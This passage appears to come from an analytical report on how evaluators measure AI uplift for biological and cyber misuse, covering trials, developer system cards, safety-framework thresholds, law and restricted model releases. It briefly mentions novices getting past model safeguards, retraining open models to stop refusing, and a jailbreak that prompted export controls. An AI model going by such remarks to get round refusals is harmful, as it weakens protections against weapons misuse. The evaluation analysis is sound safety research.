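The comparison with experts is weaker than the one between novices because researchers collected the experts' scores separately. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, notes that on both tests, experts answered different sets of questions, matched to their fields. The results show that novices with AI can match experts on this type of question, but a written test doesn't measure most of what an expert knows how to do.

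### Why the models often did better alone

On most tests, the best model did better on its own than the novices using AI. On the molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49% and the novices with AI scored 25%, even though a novice could have copied a model's answers.

A person improves on a model only by correcting more of its mistakes than they introduce. Suppose a model gets half of its answers right, and a novice keeps 80% of the right answers and corrects 5% of the wrong ones. The novice's score is

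0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%,

which is worse than the model's 50%.

Zhang and colleagues found behaviour that fits this explanation. About 83% of the people with AI tried to verify its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices also judged their own answers poorly. When people with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

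The comparison also favours the models a little, because the best model is easy to identify from the scores, which participants didn't have when they chose a model.

Novices with AI did beat the models on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 28% to the best model's 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended problems. But some of the novices' lead could come from finding the answers, since a few participants recognised questions that somebody had posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early.

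In Vaccaro and colleagues' terms, most of the combined performance came from the AI. If people mostly relay a model's answers, and often make them worse, a trial with novices understates what the model could do for someone who knew when to trust it. Safeguards didn't seem to hold the novices back much, as about 90% of those with AI showed no sign of trouble getting past them.

### Comparing the two results

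The two studies report different quantities, so the gap between 0.79 and 4.16 is hard to interpret. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word doesn't specify what a study is estimating.

On the odds-ratio scale used for both studies, the laboratory trial's main result is about 0.78, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.0 that just overlaps the other study's interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The first core task, which was measured most precisely, gives about 1.8, with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.5. The laboratory trial is therefore compatible with a substantial benefit, but a benefit on that task as large as the other study's 4.16 looks unlikely.

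Both studies took place in 2025, and participants in both could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the difference. Model generation matters more when applying the results today. Hong and colleagues say their trial shouldn't serve as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. In cybersecurity, a similar trial's findings about chatbots were out of date within months.

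Skill at using AI probably explains some of the difference. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience in testing language models, while the laboratory participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to a model. But novices in the computer-based study also used AI badly, judged by what the models could do alone, and they still gained a lot. In the laboratory, people who used AI more weren't significantly more likely to complete the first core task. This is only weak evidence that heavier use doesn't help, because people who get stuck may ask more questions.

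Many people would expect practical skill to be the main explanation, because a chatbot can describe a technique but a beginner may need to see it. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

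The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well. The researchers had expected the first core task to be hard because it depends on techniques that people usually learn from a teacher, but more than half of the internet-only group completed it, and the AI group had its largest lead there. On the second core task, the AI group finished slightly behind. People with AI requested materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the right ones, because the models often made mistakes. So at least some of the difficulty in the laboratory was in knowing what to do.

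The format of the tests explains more. A test question has a fixed answer, and a model can often produce it in one step. In the laboratory, people had to work out which questions to ask, notice when an answer was wrong, and get a long series of steps right. Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write benchmark questions, using technical terms that a beginner wouldn't know to use.

One result in the computer-based study suggests that much of AI's advantage there came from helping people find information. In a long virology task, the researchers gave the human participants the key scientific paper in advance. AI's advantage disappeared, with participants scoring 58% without AI and 53% with it. This is only one result, however, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

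*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that evaluators shouldn't directly compare uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory trials. It recommends separately measuring how people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, carry out physical work and recover from failure. The laboratory trial comes closest to doing this, and its results suggest that AI helps more reliably with the early stages than with finishing.

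### Trials by AI developers

Developers have run their own trials before releasing models, but rarely with the same design. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift, and a later one that found uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. Small laboratory trials also came before the one with 153 people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience used either an AI reasoning model or only the internet.

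Trials that developers reported in 2026 differ in who took part and what the model was compared with.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, protocol writing | Biologists with PhD-level training | Internet only, and an earlier model | 16 hours |
| Anthropic, catastrophic scenarios | Ten biologists with PhD-level training | Earlier models, in the judgement of expert graders | Up to 16 hours |
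| Reflection, planning | 20 people without scientific backgrounds | A rival's AI model | 5 hours |

In the protocol trial, Anthropic asked biologists to write complete instructions for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

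With groups this small, the averages are uncertain. People who used Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people who used its successor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days while the others had three, so the difference may not mean that the newer model was less helpful. The description of the trial also doesn't mention random assignment.

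Mythos Preview did about as well without a human participant. Five protocols it wrote as an agent averaged 4.0 critical failures. As in the computer-based study, people added little or nothing to what the model could do.

An average of 4.3 failures can be a real improvement and still be far from success. If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, each would occur about 24% of the time, and the chance of avoiding all of them would be

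(1 − 4.3 ÷ 18)^18 ≈ 0.7%.

The same calculation for Opus 4.6 gives about 0.03%. Mythos Preview would make a flawless protocol more than 20 times as likely, yet almost every attempt would still fail. Real mistakes aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be difficult for experts to carry out.

The second Anthropic trial had no internet-only group. Graders judged whether each biologist's plan was both workable and much better because of the model, and they found none that was both. This finding depends on how well the graders could imagine what each participant would have written without AI, which a control group would have measured directly.

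Reflection's trial, from November 2026, used a post-AI baseline. Ten people used only Beam, the company's open model, to plan how to recreate a known dangerous virus, and ten used only Kimi K3, a model that was already available. Beam's users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi K3's averaged 6.6. But 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one person with Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would be 1.1.

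This comparison is relevant to the decision to release Beam, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* goes further and concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift in biology. The trial can't measure uplift over having no AI model, because everyone in it had one. The low scores do limit how large that uplift could be, because AI can't have raised the share of people making progress by more than the share who made any progress with it. But only one of the ten people with Beam scored above zero, and with so few people the true rate could be as high as about 45%.

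Safeguards may also have affected the scores. Anthropic removed the safeguards from the model in its trials so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do. Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests in a separate test, and refusals may have contributed to its users' scores of zero. Someone who downloads an open model can try to train it to stop refusing.

Beam scored 61% on the pathogen test, the highest of 13 open models and about twice the experts' 31%. Yet nine of the ten beginners who used it made no progress on a written plan. The task involved no practical work, so a lack of hands-on skill can't explain the gap between the test score and the plans. Refusals by the model, the beginners' inexperience, or the difference between answering single questions and completing a long project might explain it.

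Other testing doesn't involve trial participants. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes knowledge tests, tasks for AI agents, and scientists' own assessments of a version without safeguards. On three of four knowledge tests, the model scored higher than every model SecureBio had tested before. Such results are quick to produce and useful for comparing models, but the experience with Beam suggests that a high score doesn't reliably predict what a beginner will manage to do.

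The choice of participants matters as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The protocol trial of Mythos Preview couldn't have shown this directly for that earlier model, because its participants were trained biologists. They might gain less than beginners because they have less to learn, or more because they can recognise good advice.

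### Opaque results and harder tests

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg asked whether AI companies' biology evaluations measure the risk of somebody developing a bioweapon. They said the evaluations were too opaque for outsiders to judge and argued for much harder tests.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A detailed scoring guide for a dangerous protocol would help someone trying to write one, so Reflection left several important items out of its guide. But developers could say how they assigned people to groups and publish each person's total score without helping an attacker. Reflection published individual totals, so readers can see that one participant accounts for most of the difference between the two models, which they couldn't have learned from the averages alone.

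The argument for harder tests is that models now pass many easy ones, and passing no longer shows much about danger. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert score on the pathogen test. If people using AI fail at a realistic, demanding task, that is more reassuring than a low score on a quiz, provided they had enough time and used the model well.

Success at a hard test would be alarming, but AI might not be the cause. Suppose 62 of 100 beginners with AI could complete every step of a dangerous project, and 60 of 100 could do so with only the internet. The uplift from AI would be just two percentage points, and a company that looked only at uplift might consider its model safe to release. The danger would still be very high, because most beginners could already complete the project without AI. The most helpful measures would then be those that work against everybody, such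 as controls on materials.

The laboratory trial shows a mild version of this. Experts had expected the first core task to be a serious obstacle, but 55% of the internet-only group completed it. AI may have raised the completion rate, but the task's difficulty offered fairly weak protection even without it.

Harder tests also require larger trials, because fewer people succeed. Researchers would need about 470 people in each group, six times as many as in the 2025 trial, to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. This assumes the same kind of one-sided test that Hong and colleagues had planned. Counting the steps each person completes gets more information from fewer people, but evaluators have to judge how much partial progress matters. Active Site wants to repeat its trial regularly as models and users improve. Two new models came out during the first trial,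 which lasted eight weeks.

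## How evaluators judge claims of new biological capability

The uplift trials in biology measure how much AI helps with known procedures. Anthropic's graders could check protocols against a list of critical failures only because somebody had already carried out the procedure and published it. Nobody can write such a list for a biological threat that has never existed, so these trials provide little evidence about whether AI could help create one.

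A control group doesn't help much either. Everyone without the model will probably score zero, and so will nearly everyone with it, as with a wholly new kind of cyberattack. The people most likely to succeed without AI are leading specialists, and there are too few of them to fill a trial. If someone in the AI group did produce a promising design, researchers couldn't safely test whether it would cause harm.

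Evaluators also have no agreed measure of success. A design that differs from a known one in a single detail is literally new, but that alone doesn't show how dangerous it is. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list an update to the company's threshold for novel weapons. When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it drew on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement to identify harmful scenarios. It warned that its estimates of harm were highly uncertain because historical data was so scarce.

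### Expert panels

Anthropic relies heavily on red-teaming in place of a control group. Specialists try to get harmful help from a model and then judge how much it gave them. In September 2026, Anthropic asked them to rate Claude Mythos 5.1's help from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offers nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it offers insights that few experts could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet rated one of the company's models at the level of a world-leading specialist.

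The baseline depends on what each reviewer imagines, which can vary widely. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0.

Anthropic also ran an exercise with a harmless goal, protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and a team without a specialist got the top score for innovation. Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

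This is weak evidence about the model because there were only five teams and all of them had it. Even if the specialists had taken the top two places, that result would occur by chance one time in ten.

A similar exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 used a problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the reports written with Claude Opus 5.5.

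The participants' answers and the graders' estimate are compatible, and together they suggest that the model made the work much faster. But if people could reproduce a report in three weeks, it isn't a finding that only AI could produce. The best report came from a team with phage expertise, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work, so evaluators can't rely on its description of an idea as new.

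### Harmless stand-in tasks

Developers can test some of the underlying skills directly if they choose a harmless problem. In one test, Anthropic gave models RNA sequences with scores for an unnamed property. The models had to predict the scores of other sequences and propose new ones that would score highly. Since 2018, Dyno Therapeutics, which built the test, has given it to 57 people at the leading edge of US machine learning in biology. Neither the sequences nor the goal has been published, so the models are very unlikely to have seen them in training.

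Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of the human participants on design and above the 90th on prediction, where one of its eight attempts beat the best human. This human baseline is much better than those in most biology evaluations, though the participants took the test in 2018, presumably with worse software than the model had. They also spent no more than two or three hours on it, whereas a research programme takes years.

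Anthropic calls the test necessary but insufficient. A model that fails is unlikely to design anything new and dangerous, but one that passes could still lack most of what a real project requires. Mythos 5.1 also passed a second test of this kind, on the shells of harmless viruses used in gene therapy, but Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons.

Anthropic based that judgement mainly on the human testers' reports. The model reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely suggested anything reviewers considered genuinely new, and it tended to return to the same design however people prompted it. Its assessments of its own plans were too optimistic, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Even so, Anthropic restricted access to the model's advanced biology abilities as a precaution.

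Anthropic's threshold depends on whether a model can replace one of the few world-leading specialists. A model could therefore cross it by doing what very few people can do, without exceeding human ability.

The margin seems to have narrowed during 2026. In June, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5 as about Mythos 5.1, for much the same reasons.

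Outside reviewers have criticised how much depends on these human judgements. MCNAIR reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision and points out that it rests mostly on the model's failures in red-teaming, and that the newest automated test for novel threats dated from May. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed it, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. The criticism seems fair, because a model that passes every automated test can still be judged safe because its ideas didn't impress reviewers, and Anthropic hasn't said how impressed they would need to be.

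OpenAI similarly distinguished between known and new threats in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said AI could not yet create completely unknown biological threats. The company was more worried about novices making known weapons. But the remark is a poor guide to what current models can do, because it came more than a year before GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

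### How harmless research shows that a design is new

Researchers who design useful biology also have to show that their results are new, and they can build and test their designs. Two recent projects offer examples of good evidence.

The first is the set of AI-designed phage genomes that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced in 2025. They used genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences instead of text. A single mutation can stop even the simplest genome from working, and most earlier progress was in designing individual genes or small groups of them (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*). According to McCarty, in *AI-Designed Phages*, the same group's earlier genome designs had existed only on a computer. A working genome was therefore a real advance on what design software had been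 shown to do.

The team had nearly 300 designs made, and 16 of them (about 5%) produced viable phages, according to CAS, an organisation that catalogues scientific research. Laboratory work was needed to tell those 16 from the rest.

King and colleagues also compared the new phages with natural ones. Using microscopy, they confirmed that one new phage used a packaging protein only distantly related to that of the natural phage they had used as a template. CAS adds that a mixture of the new phages killed bacteria that had become resistant to the template, which a comparable mixture of natural phages couldn't do. This is good evidence that the designs did something useful that the natural phages didn't, but weaker evidence that only AI could have produced them, because natural phages don't represent what skilled people could have designed.

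The second project is Anthropic's work on binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in this way. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that the models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets with almost no human involvement.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how the project checked for novelty. The models compared their designs with a large database of known proteins and with published binders, and discarded any that were too similar. The models did this screening themselves, but Anthropic released the designs, so anyone can repeat it. Anthropic also included two targets from recent competitions because the models were less likely to have seen successful designs for them in training.

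Passing such a screen means little unless the protein also works. A protein made of 50 building blocks, each of 20 possible types, can take 20^50 forms, or about 10^65. A random one would almost certainly match nothing in any database and be useless.

Two outside companies therefore made the proteins and measured whether they bound to their targets, without knowing which model had designed each one or how highly the model ranked it. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound. Shanehsazzadeh also reports the failures, including a target for which none of the 90 designs worked.

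People had recently entered 245 designs for one target in an open competition, and nine of them bound to it. Claude produced 90 designs for the same target, and 28 bound. Claude's best design also bound about 12 times as tightly as the competition's winner, which the researchers remade and measured alongside it. Measuring both together matters because results from different laboratories can differ for reasons unrelated to the design.

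The comparison did not control for effort, though, and Claude may have had far more help than the competitors. Anthropic allowed $10,000 of computing for each single-target campaign and gave the models a prompt of about 16,000 words, a third of which was scientific guidance on what an expert designer knows.

Anthropic's newer results show how much the choice of comparison matters. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 designed binders for three targets that were ten times as strong as the best competition entries. According to a footnote, the comparison for one of those targets covers only designs aimed at a particular part of it. A competitor's design aimed at a different part was about as strong as Claude's best.

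### When the older tools are also AI

Claude designed these proteins by running specialised design software, all of it open-source and much of it AI. Such biological design tools are narrower than language models, and many are older, which complicates the choice of baseline. If the baseline excludes all AI, evaluators credit the language model with what the design tools can do. Results against a baseline that includes the tools depend on how skilled the person using them is.

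Suppose a specialist with the best design tools gets 30% of designs to work, a beginner with the same tools gets 5%, and a language model running the tools gets 35%. The language model's success rate is five percentage points higher than the specialist's and 30 points higher than the beginner's. Both figures are correct, but reporting only one could make the model look trivial or alarming.

The tools are also improving quickly. Anthropic's models had success rates of 23–35% in the first project, which Anthropic compares with a typical 10–15% in a public database of protein designs. But Biohub, a research organisation, reports 36–88% on five targets for small binders designed with its own specialised model, ESMFold2, which Claude had used to help choose its designs. The targets weren't all the same, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they make it doubtful that Claude was better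 than a specialist with the newest tools. Mythos 5.1 later reached nearly 50% on 12 targets, which is within Biohub's range.

One of Anthropic's tests tries to separate a model's own contribution from that of existing tools. The models had to predict which altered versions of harmless virus shells would assemble correctly. They did this with only their own reasoning, with an older protein model called ESM-2, and after training a protein model of their own. With reasoning alone, Mythos 5.1 beat a simple use of ESM-2. However, Anthropic had no human baseline for this task, and a specialist would probably have got better results from ESM-2.

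In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that biological design tools could design relatively simple structures, such as individual molecules, but not a new self-replicating pathogen. They also concluded that the data needed to train a tool to design a new virus didn't exist, and stressed that a design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it.

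The phage genomes, announced later that year, weaken part of this assessment, because a phage is a virus and it replicates. They don't overturn it, because the researchers started from a natural template, most of their designs failed, and phages infect only bacteria. CAS also notes that as genomes get longer, the number of designs that people must build and test rises much faster than the cost of computing, so success with a very small genome is limited evidence about larger ones.

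The bigger change since the assessment may be in who can use the tools. In 2025, an expert still had to choose among them, set them up and judge their output, which Anthropic says took days and often weeks for each new protein. Claude did that work in a day or two. General models can also build specialised tools. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5, with only high-level human guidance, had trained a biology model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller.

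For a laboratory that already employs protein designers, this is an existing method at larger scale, since its staff could have run the same open-source software. A group without such staff gains much more, but it would still have to make and test the model's designs. Anthropic points out that even for a medicine, a strong binder is only the first step.

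## Which policy responses depend on the answer

Several AI companies use safety frameworks to decide how much protection a model needs, and these frameworks distinguish new dangers from increases in existing ones. Their wording determines what evidence would show that a model meets a framework's threshold. Most of that evidence concerns cost and skill rather than novelty.

### How companies word their thresholds

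Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI rates a model High if its abilities significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if there is a real risk that its abilities open a "qualitatively new" route, one without a close precedent. By severe harm, OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are badly injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

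OpenAI tracks a type of risk closely only if it meets several criteria, one of which is that it is "net new". An outcome is net new if it could not have been achieved at that scale, by those attackers or for that cost with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. This includes some outcomes that were already possible without AI. For example, an attack that a government could have carried out in 2021 for $10 million is net new if a criminal group can now do it for $20,000.

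A model is rated High in biology if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in making known biological threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from rising with each new model. The natural way to test for this is an uplift trial whose control group has no AI.

A model can reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in two ways. It can devise and carry out novel attack strategies from a high-level goal, or it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without human help. Elite human teams already write such exploits, so a model could count as "qualitatively new" by automating their work. That label is defensible because nobody could hire enough elite researchers to attack that many systems. Unaided runs against hardened targets, such as AISI's Zero Energy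 network, would be good evidence and don't need a human control group.

OpenAI first used the rating in roughly this way. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its upcoming model Astra. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), saying the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with stronger protections.

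OpenAI's framework commits the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework by mid-August and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. The highest rating therefore led to more safeguards but didn't prevent a broad release.

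Anthropic treats known and novel chemical and biological weapons separately. For known weapons, it considers how much a model helps people with basic technical training, which an uplift trial can measure. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold for novel weapons used to concern whether a model could help moderately resourced teams that had expert support. In May 2026 Anthropic changed it to whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon.

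The new wording changes which evidence is relevant, though Anthropic calls it a clarification. Evaluators could test the old wording by giving expert teams the model and measuring how much further they got, but to test the new wording they have to compare the model with specialists who are too scarce to recruit for a trial. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since reached version 3.4, which took effect in July. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic commits to keep certain protections at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do.

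Google DeepMind defines its levels largely by uplift. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the biology level if it helps actors with low or medium resources enough to add to expected harm at a severe scale. The February 2025 version had a cyberattack level that a model would reach by cutting the overall cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more.

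Whether an AI system meets a cost threshold like this depends heavily on the baseline. In the earlier invented example, AI made the search for a flaw 500 times cheaper than fuzzing but only 4.5 times cheaper than a specialist, so it passes a tenfold threshold only when compared with fuzzing. An evaluator who had never priced the specialist's work could easily get the wrong answer.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

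Meta came closest to requiring an AI-only finding. The highest risk level in its February 2025 framework was for a model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario leading to catastrophe. This is very hard to prove, because a sceptic can always reply that a richer team with more time would have succeeded without the model. But Meta also had a lower level for models that give significant uplift without making the whole scenario possible. It said it wouldn't release those models without first reducing the risk, so it could hold a model back even if no one had proved uniqueness.

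### Law and official guidance

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A risk can meet this definition even if the model does nothing that people couldn't do.

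SB 53 excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). The baseline is therefore the information people can find without such models, and a developer can't use the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The developer needs to find a textbook, paper or website with the same content, which is far cheaper than running a trial.

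But a beginner may not be able to find a source even if it is public. In Zhang and colleagues' virology task, AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers gave everyone the key paper, which suggests that AI had helped largely by finding it. It is also unclear whether instructions that a model assembles from forty papers count as "substantially similar" to anything already public. And the exclusion covers only information, so it wouldn't apply to an attack that a model carries out itself.

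The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is even more clearly about cost. Its descriptions of biological and cyber risks include significantly lowering barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. For cyberattacks, it mentions automated discovery of flaws and attacks at larger scale. An uplift trial or a careful cost comparison would be enough to assess these effects. The code also lets developers do less testing if they can show that a model is similarly safe to an earlier one. This makes an earlier AI model the baseline, which could shift as new models are released.

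The US guidance on misuse risk, from the AI Safety Institute within NIST, doesn't require a capability to be new either. Developers following it would need to estimate what each type of attacker could do with and without the model. The guidance is voluntary and leaves developers to decide how much extra risk is too much.

The company thresholds also matter for complying with the law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as its foundation.

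| Rule | What it concerns | Useful evidence | AI-only finding needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology | Help for novices beyond the tools of 2021 | Uplift trial without AI in the control group | No |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Unaided exploits for many hardened systems, or novel attacks | Unaided runs on hardened targets | No |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replacing world-leading specialists | Comparison with those specialists | No |
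| Google DeepMind, cyber, early 2025 | Tenfold fall in cost or resources | Costs of AI and of skilled people | No |
| Meta, highest level, 2025 | Uniquely enabling a catastrophe | Proof that no other means would work | Yes |
| SB 53 exclusion | Information available elsewhere | A public source that isn't an AI model | No |
| EU code | Lower barriers or greater impact | Uplift trial or cost comparison | No |

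### Responses that need only a fall in cost

Faster patching makes sense whether AI has gained a new ability or made an old one cheaper. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports on an open letter in which more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, because AI makes sophisticated methods cheaper and more accessible to attackers. If attackers can turn a published fix into an exploit within a day, a hospital needs to install fixes quickly, regardless of how the flaw was found. The main drawback is that hurried updates sometimes break systems.

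The case for giving defenders free scans doesn't depend on AI finding flaws that other methods can't, either. Free scans are most useful for volunteer projects like radare2. Novelty matters mainly for choosing the tool. If a fuzzer would find most of the same flaws for less money, a funder could pay for fuzzing and spend the savings on people to fix them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for putting advanced AI into defenders' hands, but it also lists underfunded maintenance among decades-old problems. Free scans make that problem worse if nobody has time to deal with the results.

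Access checks, which limit a model's riskier abilities to approved users, are worthwhile if the model greatly helps people who would fail the checks. In the three-step attack described earlier, the model raised a criminal group's chance of success by almost 65 percentage points and a state agency's by less than five. Checks that stopped the criminal group would prevent most of the added risk, even though the agency could already do everything the model does. Access checks are therefore particularly useful against existing methods at larger scale. But they also exclude some defenders, such as hobbyist maintainers with no employer to vouch for them.

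A realistic possibility of serious harm is enough to justify government testing before release, because testing is how officials find out whether the danger is real. Intelligence agencies may also know about secret tools and attacks, which would let them compare a model with a baseline that outside evaluators can't see. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for code-breaking and protecting government communications, already examines unreleased models and occasionally slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime. The secrecy protects sensitive findings, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials are using a sensible baseline.

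### Project Glasswing and restricted release

Restricted release works only if the people it shuts out can't get the same ability elsewhere, so the relevant comparison is with other AI models that attackers can use. It can work even if the ability isn't unique to AI, because withholding a cheap substitute for experts can stop people who have no access to experts.

Project Glasswing relied on this kind of scarcity. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it, along with usage credits, to organisations that build or maintain widely used software. It expected other developers to have similar models before long, so it wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first. This policy would have made sense even if the model had only made expert work much cheaper, though Anthropic argued that it could do things earlier methods couldn't.

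The value of giving defenders a head start depends on how long it lasts and how quickly they can use it. Suppose attackers with a capable model would find 2,000 serious flaws in a group of programs, and maintainers can fix 300 a month. A five-month head start lets maintainers fix 1,500 before attackers get a similar model, while a one-month head start lets them fix only 300. If maintainers can fix only 50 a month, they will fix 250 in five months, leaving 1,750 unfixed.

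OpenAI broadly released GPT-6 Astra a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Astra had safeguards, so its release date doesn't show when attackers could freely use abilities like Mythos Preview's. AISLE's tests suggest that small public models already had some of these abilities in April, while Semgrep's suggest that those models rarely found the showcased flaws unless pointed to them. If AISLE is closer to the truth, Glasswing kept less from attackers than Anthropic thought, though its partners still benefited from the credits and the organised search.

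Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a June 2026 US government directive requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government didn't publish the order, so outsiders couldn't fully examine the case for it.

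Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the restrictions. SC Media reports that the signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They also argued that the jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that led to the government's decision had only enabled secure code review. By June nearly 150 people had signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), and Stamos warned of a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research".

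The signatories were comparing the model with other AI models, a post-AI baseline, when they called it "not uniquely good." If attackers had other models nearly as good, the restriction mostly hurt defenders who followed the rules. But a model can be better than its rivals without being unique, and a criminal group may gain a lot from a modest improvement. Published comparisons at the time were mixed, so the signatories' claim was plausible but unproven.

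The restrictions lasted 18 days. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* dates their end to June 30. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the commerce secretary cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion risk concerns whether the models would reach the wrong people, not whether their abilities were new.

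OpenAI also restricted some of Astra's cyber abilities and admitted that this would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). How much defensive work is lost also depends on the baseline. A bank with its own experts and good non-AI tools can manage without the blocked features, but a small charity probably can't.

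### Limits on open weights

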